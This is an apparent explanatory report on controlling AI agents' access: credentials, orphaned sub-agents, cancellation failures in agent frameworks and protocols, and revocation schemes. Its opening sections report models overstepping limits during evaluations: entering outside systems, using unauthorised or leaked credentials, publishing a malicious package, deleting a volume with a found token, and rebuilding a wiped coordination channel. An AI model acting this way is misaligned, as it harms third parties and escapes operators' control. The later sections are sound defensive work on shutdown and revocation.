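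Anthropic has examined four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. It described the first three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and at the time considered them closer to operational failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real. Credentials played the clearest part in the case of Claude Mythos 5, which tried to use credentials for online payment processors. It later published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Each run involved a single Claude instance, with no sub-agents and no contact with other agents.

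To measure the behaviour, Anthropic built an exercise in which the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text that it can only reach by going outside the task's stated limits. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These figures cover harmful actions in general, so the share that involved unauthorised credentials could be much lower. The newer models also acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic had previously described related behaviour in its system cards, the reports it publishes on testing its models. In one example, Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

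OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. With the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial coding agent, the rate was less than 1% of the rate with the lighter set-up it uses for research models. OpenAI reports this large reduction only as a ratio. If the rate with the lighter set-up were 50%, the rate with the commercial one would be below 0.5%, which could still mean thousands of cases in a million difficult tasks.

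Impossible tasks seem to prompt agents to use credentials they weren't given. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic's exercise had no permitted solution, and the PocketOS agent looked for a token after a credential failed. Agents often meet such obstacles in ordinary work, including expired logins, missing files and overly narrow permissions. A company that tightens its agents' scopes but leaves old keys in readable files may therefore give the agents more occasions to look for those keys.

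Some models behave better when they have clear information about what is authorised. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. Instructions are therefore worth writing, but they are not a substitute for removing the credential.

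### Old mistakes with a new kind of user

Security engineers could reasonably call all of this poor secret storage. PocketOS kept a token with full permissions in a file, Hugging Face users published their tokens, and WorkOS let a development password reach production. A human intruder could have exploited any of these, and the customer who lost a Railway volume on 13 April had already encountered the same missing safeguard. WorkOS took this view before its October incident, when it described the misuse of an agent's long-lived credential as "the oldest failure mode in the book", only faster. It later wrote in a bulletin that proper controls would have mitigated or entirely prevented the incident.

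As a test of that view, the last two columns of the table describe what two familiar remedies would have done. These entries are judgements, not findings by the companies.

| Case | Agents involved | A narrower scope | A short lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PocketOS | One; no report of sub-agents | Would have prevented the deletion, since a token for domains only could not delete a volume | Would probably have helped, if the token had expired after the work on domains |
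| Hugging Face | About 700 peers | Would have slowed the agents, which could have tried to open accounts of their own | Would have disabled many leaked user tokens, but not credentials taken from running servers |
| WorkOS | One; no report of sub-agents | Would have exposed fewer records | Would have made little difference while the tool accepted a guessable credential |

Ordinary security hygiene would thus have stopped one incident and reduced the harm in the others. It is the best measure available, and all three companies could have adopted it without a theory of AI behaviour.

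But the same evidence suggests that agents make neglecting it more dangerous. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that agents bring "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test". Most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the campaign failed. Suppose each independent attempt has a 0.01% chance of finding something useful. A person who makes 100 attempts has about a 1% chance of at least one success, while an agent that makes 17,600 has about an 83% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because agents learn from failures and share what they find, which probably makes persistence more effective than this calculation suggests. A badly stored secret that was fairly safe because few people would bother to look for it is much less safe when agents can search this persistently.

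Agents also change who might use the credential. Companies usually protect secrets against outsiders and dishonest employees, but nobody was attacking PocketOS. A tool its developers had chosen used the token while doing a job they had given it. Checking whether the caller was a trusted program would not have helped, and the API received only a valid token. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler observes in *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* that far fewer organisations record which credentials their agents use than keep lists of their AI projects. Such a record would need to include credentials the agents could find as well as those they were given.

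The cases are poor evidence that agents gather access for its own sake. PocketOS's agent used one token to get past one obstacle, and WorkOS reports no sign of a purpose beyond the researcher's benchmark. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion deliberately collected, stored and shared credentials, and they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. Even so, both investigations tie this effort to the test. OpenAI concludes that the agents were looking for solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Anthropic likewise found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents. An agent can acquire far more access than anyone gave it without a long-term plan, but only if working credentials are within reach.

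Few of these credentials were orphaned in the strict sense. The domain token may still have had a use, Hugging Face's servers depended on their production credentials, and some of the exposed user tokens may have belonged to people who used them every day. The clearest exception was the copy of the signing key that OpenAI's agents abandoned on 13 July and other agents picked up six days later. A search limited to accounts without owners would have missed most of these credentials, which were dangerous because they were live, powerful and easy to find or guess.

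## Sub-agents and tasks that continue after the parent stops

If the manager cancels the quarterly report and the software fails to stop the sales and costs agents, the company can find them by checking which programs are running on its machines. It is harder to find work that no longer needs a running agent, such as a message waiting in a queue or a job scheduled for Friday morning. Such work can run on the manager's authority days after all the agents have stopped.

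### How work outlives its parent

When a program stops, the operating system frees its memory and closes its connections, but it does not take back anything the program has already handed to other software. Even on one machine, a child process on Linux normally keeps running if its parent dies. The table lists some ways the quarterly report could continue after a cancellation.

| What remains | Example | What would end it |
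| --- | --- | --- |
| A sub-agent on another machine | The costs agent, running on a separate server | A stop signal that reaches that server, or a time limit |
| A queued message, which a queue stores until a worker program collects it | An instruction to email the finished report to the board | Deleting the message, or a worker that refuses it |
| A scheduled job | A nightly refresh of the sales figures, which the data agent set up | Deleting the job |
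| A callback, in which an outside service contacts the company when it finishes | The accounting service finishes an export, and its call starts a new agent to process the file | Removing the callback address |
| A reservation, which a later request confirms | A slot at a printing firm for paper copies | Cancelling the reservation, or letting it lapse |

Queues and schedulers are designed to let tasks continue after the program that created them stops. Companies use them so that work survives a crash, and a queue handles a deliberate stop the same way as a crash unless someone also removes the message.

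### Three controls for orphaned sub-agents

Reid and colleagues, who wrote their guidance at Australia's Gradient Institute, call orphaned sub-agents "unauthorised sub-agent instances". They regard them as a sign that the organisation is not managing its agents' identities and lifecycles properly, and they recommend three controls:

- Recursive shutdown: an agent that receives a stop signal passes it on to its sub-agents.
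- A limited lifespan: each agent shuts down automatically after a set time, even if no signal arrives.
- Caps on population and resources: the platform limits how many sub-agents can run at once, how fast they can call APIs and how much computing they can use.

Recursive shutdown is meant to prevent orphaned sub-agents, whereas the other two controls limit the harm once they exist. However, recursive shutdown only works if the parent is still running. If the data agent crashes, it cannot signal the sales agent or the costs agent to stop. It is safer for the platform to keep its own list of descendants and stop them itself. The platform should block new sub-agents before it sends the stop signal, or the data agent could start another one while the signal is on its way.

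A lifespan limit works without the parent, as long as software outside the agent enforces it. The limit is hard to choose because one long enough for a slow task also gives an orphan a long time to act. Suppose a platform allows ten sub-agents at once, each making up to 60 calls a minute for up to two hours. If the parent stops just after starting them, they can make up to 72,000 more calls. A ten-minute limit would reduce that to 6,000, but would also end any legitimate task that takes longer.

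*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that enforces such limits. A supervising program on each machine starts child tasks and terminates any that exceed their lease, deadline or quota. Agents never hold the credentials for the devices they control, so they must send each action through this program.

These controls cover only sub-agents that the platform knows about. A scheduled job has no parent to pass on a signal, and until it starts, there is no process to terminate. Independent agents can resume work that others left behind. During the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the package store that agents were using as a message board. According to Zhan and colleagues, newly started agents had built another message board within two days.

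### Cancelling a run in six agent frameworks

Stopping an agent can fail even inside a single program. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source software frameworks for building agents. The tests used no language model. Instead, ordinary code called a tool that wrote a line to a log when its action took effect. Khan cancelled the run or let a deadline pass while the tool was working, then checked whether the line appeared after the caller had seen the cancellation or timeout.

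Khan left out the model, which removed a source of randomness, so any late action came from the framework. Khan also defined failure beforehand and got the same results in at least three separate computing environments.

| Framework | Did the action take effect after the caller saw a cancellation? | Did it take effect after the caller saw a timeout? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangGraph | Yes with a blocking tool, no with an asynchronous one | Yes |
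| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes with a blocking tool; no result for an asynchronous one | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes with a blocking tool, no with an asynchronous one | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes with a blocking tool, no with an asynchronous one | No with an asynchronous tool; the framework refuses to set its own timeout on a blocking one |
| CrewAI | Yes with a blocking tool; no result for an asynchronous one | No, but only because the caller had to wait past the deadline until the action had finished |
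| LangGraph.js | Yes, even with an asynchronous tool | Yes |

An asynchronous tool in Python regularly returns control to the program running it, for instance while waiting for a database reply, and the framework can cancel it at those points. A blocking tool keeps control until it finishes, so frameworks run it on a separate thread. Python has no safe way to stop a thread from outside, so the framework stops waiting and reports a cancellation while the thread keeps running. JavaScript can't interrupt either kind of tool, which is why LangGraph.js failed even with an asynchronous one.

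Whether cancellation works therefore depends on details that whoever presses the stop button cannot see. If a developer replaces an asynchronous database library with a blocking one, cancellation may stop working even though nobody has changed a setting. The OpenAI framework rejects a timeout on a blocking tool, which is the most sensible response in the table because the developer learns about the problem before the agent runs.

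Khan ran similar tests on Temporal, which records each step of a workflow so it can resume after a crash. A blocking task acted after the caller had seen the cancellation. When the same task sent regular progress signals, called heartbeats, it received the cancellation and stopped without acting. A task that overran its deadline still acted after the caller had seen a timeout. Temporal's documentation describes both behaviours, so neither is a bug, but if a developer leaves out the heartbeats, cancelling the task will not stop it. In all of these tests, cancellation worked only when the running code gave the system regular chances to interrupt it.

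Khan ranks late actions as less severe than the other failures in the study because only the action already under way escapes each time. That is reasonable for a tool that writes one row to a database, but if the tool starts a sub-agent, that one action creates an agent with its own tools and credentials.

The tests use the smallest programs that can reproduce the failure, so they do not show how often it happens. Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found two clear user reports of failed cancellation. In one, part of a LangGraph workflow did not stop when someone cancelled the run. In the other, a LlamaIndex task ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. The LlamaIndex report suggests that the framework's clean timeout result does not hold for every kind of task.

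Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that must approve every action before it takes effect. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate blocks that run's remaining actions, whether or not the framework has stopped them. It blocked the late actions in all six frameworks and added about a millisecond to each write. Like the ledger for dividing budgets, it works only on actions that pass through it.

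### Why A2A and MCP cannot guarantee cancellation

An agent that delegates work to another company's service can only send a message asking the service to stop, because it cannot end a process on that company's machines. This message is defined as a request in both MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets one agent delegate tasks to another.

*Cancellation* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) version released on 28 July, sets the rules for cancelling ordinary MCP requests. A server that receives a cancellation should stop working on the request and free its resources. But the server may ignore the cancellation if it does not recognise the request, has already finished or cannot cancel that kind of work. The client should disregard any response that arrives afterwards. If an agent cancels a payment and the server makes it anyway, the agent may therefore discard the only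 message that would have shown that the payment went through.

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts both protocols, tasks first appeared in the November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, and longer jobs now use an extension that came with the July version. Under the protocol's *Tasks* rules, the server returns an identifier that the client uses to check the job's progress. When the client asks to cancel, the server must acknowledge the request but does not have to stop the work. The job's status may remain "working" and later change to "completed".

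The client may delete everything it has stored about the job as soon as it sends the cancellation. This is unwise for any job that can spend money or change data, because the deleted data may include the identifier the agent would need to find out what happened.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server will try to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed", since the task may already have finished or reached a stage where the server does not support cancellation. Ghumare (2026), in the developer guide *A2A v1.0*, explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The client receives a description of the agent, a task identifier and the task's states, but does not see the agent's tools, memory or plan. Even when a task is marked "cancelled", the client therefore cannot tell whether the remote agent had started sub-agents or queued messages of its own.

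Neither protocol could guarantee more, because a service may have sent an email or submitted a payment just before the cancellation arrived, and no message can undo that. An acknowledgement shows only that the server received the request, not that the work has stopped.

Even a cancellation that works perfectly ends only one task, and other agents may already have used its output. Zhan and colleagues tested this in a smart-home system where a planning agent produced a schedule with a faulty entry and an assistant then read it. An alert went off 15 seconds after the assistant started serving requests. Blocking the schedule at its source at that point made no difference, and an average of 13 faulty commands still reached a lamp, the same number as with no intervention.

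AIRLOCK records which agents have read which data, so it could trace the faulty entry to the assistant. It blocked all 13 commands and left an unrelated automation agent running. Stopping the assistant's whole team also protected the lamp, but ended its answers to users. In the wider tests, the built-in controls of A2A and LangGraph either contained at most 33.3% of faults or kept at most 16% of the healthy work without redoing it. Only 1 of the 76 preventable actions had been issued when the alert went off, so cancelling the actions already waiting would have missed the other 75.

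### When every check says the agent has stopped

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a separate paper from their work on budgets, give an example in which three checks all indicate that an agent has stopped, yet it can still cause an action. It involves two roots, which could be two employees called A and B, and a worker program that serves both. If the reservation is for airline seats, the example goes like this:

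1. Acting for A, an agent asks an airline to hold two seats. It also puts a message in a queue telling the worker to confirm them.
2. A cancels the trip, and the system acknowledges the cancellation.
3. The control software revokes the agent's token and sees that the agent's process has exited.
4. The worker collects the message and confirms the seats.

A now has two tickets for a cancelled trip. The acknowledgement was genuine, the token no longer worked and the process had ended. But the queue had already accepted the message, and the final step did not need the agent's token or process.

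Stopping the worker would prevent the purchase, but it would also end legitimate work for B. Letting it run would leave A's withdrawn authority usable inside a shared program. Zhu and Wang therefore try to prove quiescence, which means that A's original grant can no longer cause any new protected action. An action is protected if a service must check its authority before allowing it. Quiescence is a narrower condition than everything having stopped.

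### Proving that a root's authority has ended

Their procedure has six steps.

1. Retire the root's authority. A central ledger marks A's current grant as retired, and from then on nobody can issue or delegate new authority under it. In the same transaction, the ledger fixes a list of every service the work could reach and every message already sent under the grant. Work that already has authority can continue for now.

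2. Identify the work that depends on A. The ledger records which grant each piece of work is actually using. If B's grant independently permits the same operation, the work can move to B's grant after a fresh check. It cannot continue merely because B might have permitted it, and work that needed approval from both A and B has lost its authority.

3. Place a barrier at each service. Once the airline installs its barrier, it refuses any new action under A's retired grant. If it accepted a confirmation before installing the barrier, it issues a signed receipt for that action. Each service needs only its own record of what came before and after its barrier, so the services do not need synchronised clocks.

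4. Account for messages in transit. Each message has a unique identifier and must have exactly one recorded outcome: a known recipient accepted it, a barrier refused it or it expired.

5. Collect a signed report from each service. It covers the service's barrier, any work still open, the messages it sent or received, and anything the service could not establish.

6. Combine the reports and give one of three answers.

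The messages need separate treatment because each service can correctly report that it has no work left while work still exists between them. Suppose the queue reports that it is empty just after sending the worker a message, and the worker reports that it is idle just before receiving it. Both reports are true, but the message can still cause a purchase. The procedure prevents this by requiring these three sets to match:

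```
messages sent under the grant before it was retired
    = messages on the fixed list
    = messages with a recorded outcome
```

The software compares identifiers, because two totals could agree even if it had counted one message twice and lost another.

The possible answers are:

| Answer | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| Quiescent | Every listed service has a barrier, and the records account for all work and messages under the grant |
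| Not quiescent | The records show something that is still live, such as an open task or an undelivered message |
| Indeterminate | Nothing is known to be live, but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory |

"Not quiescent" takes priority over "indeterminate", so the result still reflects a known problem at one service when evidence from another is missing. Waiting alone does not change the result, so if the airline has not replied after an hour, it is still indeterminate.

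In the airline example, the barrier would refuse the worker's confirmation if it arrived after the airline installed the barrier. But the worker might confirm the seats before then, even though the ledger has already retired A's grant. The final answer could still be "quiescent", because the purchase has a receipt and A's grant cannot cause another purchase. A would still own the tickets and would have to request a refund separately. The worker may also still be busy with B's work when the answer is "quiescent".

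### What the 17 cases tested

Zhu and Wang built a version that runs on a single machine and tested it on 17 cases. In the main comparison, the system had scheduled an action before anyone tried to stop it. In each case, the worker acknowledged the cancellation but still attempted the action.

| What the system did | Cases | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acknowledged a cancellation only | 2 | The late action succeeded both times |
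| Also retired the grant | 1 | The late action succeeded |
| Also placed a barrier at the service | 2 | The service refused the action both times |
| Restarted after placing the barrier | 1 | The service refused the action |
| Received the action from a process with outdated records | 1 | The service refused the action |

The other ten cases tested the remaining rules, such as whether work could move to another root and whether the system detected a message in transit. All 17 cases had the expected result. Eleven ended with one of the three answers: six quiescent, three not quiescent and two indeterminate. A separately written checker produced the same results for all 17 and rejected 44 altered records, even though the testers had recalculated the codes that would normally expose tampering.

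This is good evidence about what stops a late action. The action and its timing were the same in the first three rows, and only the barrier made a difference. The finding also fits Khan's results, in which an external gate stopped actions that the frameworks had failed to cancel. But Zhu and Wang designed the cases themselves and used local records in place of a real airline, queue or outside agent. The tests do not show how long the procedure would take across real companies or how often it would reach a definite answer.

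### Services that reveal too little

The procedure cannot give a positive answer if a service provides no usable evidence. Suppose the airline will not report whether a confirmation is pending, cannot install a barrier, sets no firm expiry time and gives no other sign of what it will do. It may have lost the confirmation, or it may process it tomorrow. Today's evidence is the same in both cases, so no software that relies on it can tell them apart. Zhu and Wang require the answer "indeterminate" in such cases, and that answer may never change if the airline never reveals more.

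This result would probably be common with current services. A2A is designed for agents that do not reveal their internal workings, and neither A2A nor MCP requires a server to prove that cancelled work has ended. To support a positive answer, an A2A service would also have to prove that the task had ended or that a barrier was in place, and account for any work it had passed on. An MCP service would need a comparable record of sub-tasks and a barrier at the point where actions take effect.

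A firm expiry time may be the easiest of these to obtain. If the airline guarantees that unconfirmed seats lapse after 24 hours and refuses later confirmations, the company can rely on that without seeing inside the airline's systems. The guarantee must also cover any work derived from the reservation, and it depends on a trustworthy clock.

The list of services creates a different risk, because the proof covers only the services on it. For the quarterly report, an administrator created the accounting key outside the delegation chain, so the accounting service could easily be missing from the list. If it is, the software could answer "quiescent" while the costs agent continues to read expenses. If the service is on the list, deleting the key would act as a barrier to new requests. The company would still need to find out whether the service had already accepted an export that it would finish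 without checking the key again.

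## Withdrawing access from a chain of agents

If the manager cancels the quarterly report, the company must decide which agents should lose their access and then get every service to refuse them. The decision is simple when each agent has one parent, because every agent below the cancelled grant should lose access. It is harder when the data agent also works for another department. Even after the company withdraws a credential, a service may keep accepting it for seconds or hours.

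### Recursive revocation in databases

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes an early scheme for granting and withdrawing access in System R, an IBM database with no central administrator. Whoever creates a table can grant other users the right to read or change it, and can add a "grant option" that lets them pass the right on. Users can withdraw only the grants they made themselves. After a withdrawal, permissions should be as they would have been if the grant had never happened, so anyone whose access depended on that grant loses it too.

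An obvious shortcut is to let a user keep a right as long as some other grant of it remains. This fails when grants form a loop. Suppose the manager created the sales table, and these grants of permission to read it follow:

```
time  5   manager     → data agent
time 10   data agent  → sales agent
time 15   sales agent → data agent
```

If the manager revokes the first grant, each agent still has a grant from the other, though neither can trace its access back to the manager. System R avoids this by comparing times, and keeps a grant only if the user who made it still has a grant received earlier. The data agent's only remaining incoming grant dates from time 15, so System R revokes the grant the data agent made at time 10. The sales agent then has no access, so System R also revokes its grant back to the data agent.

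The original scheme was flawed because it kept only the earlier of two identical grants. Suppose the sales agent never makes its grant at time 15. Instead, the finance director gives the data agent the same permission at time 20, and the data agent repeats its grant to the sales agent at time 30. The database doesn't record this repeat grant. When the manager revokes the first grant, the data agent keeps its access through the finance director, but the sales agent loses access because its only recorded grant came before the finance director's. A 1978 correction made the database keep every grant, so the one from time 30 would preserve the sales agent's access.

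*The Griffith-Wade Scheme*, a 2005 set of lecture slides from Purdue University, describes the mechanism as essentially unchanged in the database systems of that time.

The person revoking access does not always want it to survive automatically. The manager cannot see the finance director's grant, so cannot predict whether the sales agent will keep its access. Griffiths and Wade therefore also proposed labelled grants. If the manager labels a grant and the data agent passes it on under the same label, revoking the manager's grant removes the sales agent's labelled grant, even if the data agent has the same permission from somebody else. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, added the opposite option, a revocation that does not cascade. This could be useful when an employee changes jobs while the agents they authorised still have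 work to do. It would be a bad way to deal with a compromised account, because every permission the intruder had granted would remain.

### Agents with more than one parent

With agents, there may be no single database that records every grant. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, a study from August, treat delegations as arrows in a graph and propose a rule for withdrawing one. The agents that should lose access are exactly those whose every path to a root used the withdrawn delegation. If G is the set of delegations, reach(G) is the set of agents with at least one path from a root, and e is the withdrawn delegation, then:

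```
agents that lose access = reach(G) minus reach(G without e)
```

The formula and the rule in words are equivalent. An agent drops out of the second set and loses access exactly when every path to it uses e, because any path that avoids e remains after e is removed. Software can find which agents lose access by tracing the graph with and without e, which took about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

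The calculation has to be separate for each permission. If the manager withdraws the data agent's permission to read expenses, the agent should lose that permission even though the head of personnel has granted it access to salaries.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the rule with small examples that translate easily to the quarterly report. Suppose the manager starts a planning agent as well as the report agent, and both let the data agent read the sales tables:

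```
manager → report agent   → data agent → sales agent
manager → planning agent → data agent
```

If the report agent withdraws its delegation, no agent should lose access, because the data agent and the sales agent still have a path through the planning agent. A simple cascade would cut off both, because it revokes everything below the withdrawn delegation. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation.

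Under-revocation can happen when a chain crosses into another organisation. Suppose the report agent is the data agent's only parent, and the data agent delegates to an agent at an outside accounting firm. If the report agent withdraws its delegation, both agents below it should lose access. But if the company's software can revoke access only inside the company, the data agent will lose its access while the accounting firm's agent keeps its own.

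The effects of simultaneous withdrawals must be calculated together. Suppose the report agent and the planning agent both withdraw their delegations to the data agent. If a program calculates each withdrawal separately and combines the results, it revokes nothing, because each calculation still includes the other path. The program must delete both delegations before tracing the graph to remove the data agent and the sales agent. In tests on random graphs, combining separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of simultaneous withdrawals. Companies are most likely to make this mistake in an emergency, when they cancel many delegations at once.

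VERA can preserve access that System R would revoke. Suppose the data agent delegated to the sales agent before the planning agent delegated to the data agent. If the report agent then withdrew its grant, System R would cut off the sales agent, because without that grant the data agent would have had no access to pass on at the time. VERA's rule requires only that a path exist now, so the sales agent would keep its access. This avoids interrupting useful work, but a later grant for another purpose can preserve an old delegation that nobody has reconsidered.

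Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each, to see how often simpler rules go wrong. At least one agent had several parents in 13 of the combinations, and agents from different organisations shared an agent in 8. They then used the 500 traces to replay 1,960 withdrawals, one at a time.

| Rule | Exactly right | Main error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VERA's rule | 100% | None |
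| Cut off everything below the delegation | 35.7% | Cut off the shared agent in all 320 selected cases where it had another parent |
| Cut off everything below it within one organisation | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of access should have crossed into another organisation |

VERA's perfect score shows only that the software works, because its own rule defined the right answers. The other rows are more informative, though they depend on workflows the researchers wrote for the study. As a partial check, the researchers extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 independent LangGraph applications and found a node with several parents in 31 of the graphs. But these graphs show which program steps can follow others, which is not quite the same as delegation, and more than half contained loops that VERA's rule cannot handle without further processing.

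VERA also lets a service check the result without consulting a central server. The parent's organisation signs each delegation, and the child's organisation signs a list of every delegation the child has accepted. Without that list, someone could make a working agent appear disconnected by leaving out one of its parents. The software rejected all 260 attempts to do this in the replayed traces. It cannot protect against an organisation that signs contradictory records.

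The rule assumes that any one path is enough to keep a permission. If a payment needs approval from both the manager and the finance director, losing either approval should end the permission, but VERA would keep it as long as the other remained. The study also leaves out how revocations reach the services that must enforce them.

In Zhu and Wang's ledger, where no agent has two parents, withdrawing an ancestor's grant disqualifies all of its descendants, including any that are offline. The broker refuses them when they next try to act. A descendant can continue only if someone outside the chain issues it a new, independent grant.

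### Restricting access without revoking it

Revoking access may be too drastic when a company only suspects a problem. Surapani and colleagues list poisoned memory and detected prompt injection among the events that should trigger revocation, but monitors can raise false alarms about both, and cutting off a whole branch of agents each time would interrupt too much legitimate work.

*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026), a design published in November, proposes reducing what agents may do while leaving their credentials valid. In its main example, a user delegates to agent A, A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, which may read and write to a protected resource. A monitor then reports that A's security has deteriorated. Each time C makes a request, a policy program outside the language model checks the condition of the agents above C in the chain. Under the example's policy, C may still read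 but not write. The program also refuses the write if the record of A's condition is missing or out of date.

Restrictions can also pass from a sub-agent to its parent. If C reads a malicious document, the policy can limit what its parent, B, does in the same branch of work while B's unrelated tasks continue. This would suit the attack Unit 42 demonstrated, in which a malicious research agent manipulated its parent into buying shares.

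Khan and Syed present worked cases but no measurements, and their design relies on other software to detect the compromise. The credentials stay valid, so the design works only on requests that pass through the policy program.

### How a service learns of a revocation

A service cannot tell from a credential alone whether someone has revoked it. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking authority, explains that a valid signature and an unexpired date show that the credential is genuine and within its stated period. To check for revocation, the service needs a live answer from the issuer or a recent signed statement. The protocol sets a maximum age for such statements based on factors such as the transaction's risk, so a payment could require a more recent statement than a request to read a file.

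There are four common approaches, and each trades delay against availability.

| Approach | Longest use after revocation | If the connection fails | Running cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The service asks the issuer at each use | Until the next request, or longer if the service stores answers | The service must refuse everyone or accept requests unchecked | One check per request |
| Tokens have short lifetimes | The rest of the token's lifetime | Work stops when agents cannot renew their tokens | One renewal per lifetime |
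| The issuer pushes a notice to services | The time the notice takes to reach every service | The old credential keeps working, usually until it expires | A few messages per revocation |
| The credential needs a regular heartbeat from the parent | About 40 seconds with a ten-second heartbeat | Sub-agents lose access although nobody revoked it | One small message per child every ten seconds |

Asking the issuer each time makes revocations take effect soonest, but it makes every service dependent on the issuer. Services can store recent answers to reduce that dependence, but revocations then take longer to take effect. System R similarly checked a user's permission to a table once per transaction and then relied on a stored copy, so a revocation had no effect until the transaction ended.

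All four approaches apply only to new requests, not to jobs that a service has already accepted.

### Notices that arrive without taking effect

Pushed notices can fail after everyone involved has confirmed receipt. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a revocation into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. The sender puts a notice in its queue.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
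4. The receiver stores it.
5. Every gateway that controls access to tools starts refusing the credential.
6. No further action under the credential takes effect during a set period.

The researchers built a system on 16 cloud machines. Two receivers each passed revocation notices to four gateways, which guarded a file service and a database. After the identity server revoked an agent's session, a firewall rule blocked the path from the second receiver to its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the identity server recorded a successful delivery. Its four gateways kept accepting the old credential, and 112 of 225 test calls (49.78%) took effect. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a separate set of machines. Once the researchers restored the path, the gateways refused every call.

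The researchers assigned exactly 112 of the calls to the disconnected gateways, so the 49.78% follows from the design and is not an estimate of how often revocation fails. They found that the first four stages looked identical whether or not the gateways had received the notice. A monitoring system limited to those stages therefore could not detect the difference.

A further test used an existing benchmark agent, which could react to refusals. In 20 runs with working delivery, the agent made 31 calls after the revocation, and the gateways refused them all. In 20 runs with the blocked path, it made 344 calls and changed files or databases 145 times. One model and ten tasks are too few to give a general rate, but the agent used the leftover access without a prepared list of calls.

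Services can instead poll, or regularly check for new notices. This also worked, but it could not recover a notice that a receiver had already acknowledged, because the sender no longer treated it as undelivered. The company would need confirmation from the gateways and would have to try again wherever confirmation was missing.

In a model with 1,000 gateways, researchers compared polling with a method that combined pushed notices and a separate repair path. With 20% of normal delivery suppressed, the combined method let through 0.9 outdated calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 for polling. It used 8.0 messages per gateway at that level and 9.5 at 50% suppression, which exceeded the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set beforehand. Polling used 6.0 at both levels. Extra repair paths therefore reduce leftover access, but they require the most messages when the network is least reliable.

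### How lifetimes add up along a chain

Short-lived tokens need no notices, but their lifetimes can add up. Suppose every token lasts for a time L, and an agent can give its child a full-length token whenever its own is still valid. The first token expires at L. If its holder issues a child token just before then, the child's token expires just before 2L. The child can do the same for its own child:

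```
depth 0    until L
depth 1    until almost 2L
depth 2    until almost 3L
depth d    until almost (d + 1)L
```

With one-hour tokens and four levels of sub-agents, the deepest agent can still have access almost five hours after the first grant. If services do not check the rest of the chain, that agent could keep access for up to four hours after the first token is revoked, because a child token issued just before the revocation lasts another hour and each further level can add an hour.

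Capping each child's expiry at its parent's removes this growth, because every token in the chain then expires by L. AGENTCAP and InterSAGE both include such a cap. But agents that start late get little time. If the data agent starts the sales agent 55 minutes into the hour, the sales agent has five minutes for its query.

If agents can renew their tokens freely, the cap sets no final end date. If the issuer checks the manager's grant before each renewal, and the cap still applies, every agent in the chain loses access within L of the withdrawal. L limits only how long a withdrawal takes to work, so the task itself can run for days.

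### Credentials that need a heartbeat

A company can also make a child's access depend on regular signs of life from its parent. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, describes a design that works like this:

1. The parent gives its child a credential linked to a special signing key that the parent keeps.
2. Every ten seconds, the parent uses that key to sign a heartbeat containing the number of the current time interval, and sends it to the child.
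3. When the child calls a service, the service sends it a random number. The child signs this number together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks both signatures and uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is recent.

The service needs only the parent's public key, which it has stored in advance, so it does not have to contact an issuer. If someone stops the parent, the heartbeats stop and the child's credential soon becomes useless, even if nobody can reach the child. The maximum delay is:

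```
maximum accepted age + heartbeat interval + allowance for clock error
```

With the recommended ten-second interval, the worst-case delay is about 40 seconds. Deochake describes this as 90 times shorter than with OAuth, but that assumes a one-hour token that services never check with the issuer. Compared with a five-minute certificate, the delay is 7.5 times shorter. Deochake's comparison table also lists a delay of 15 to 60 minutes for OAuth introspection, in which a service checks a token with the issuer. Those figures are typical token lifetimes. A service that checked the token at each use would detect the revocation at the next request.

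In tests of the design, all the descendants in a four-level tree of 49 agents lost access within the predicted time. When prompt injection had bypassed their other safeguards, agents still made no successful tool calls after revocation. The design made tool calls by GPT-4o-mini agents take 0.71% longer.

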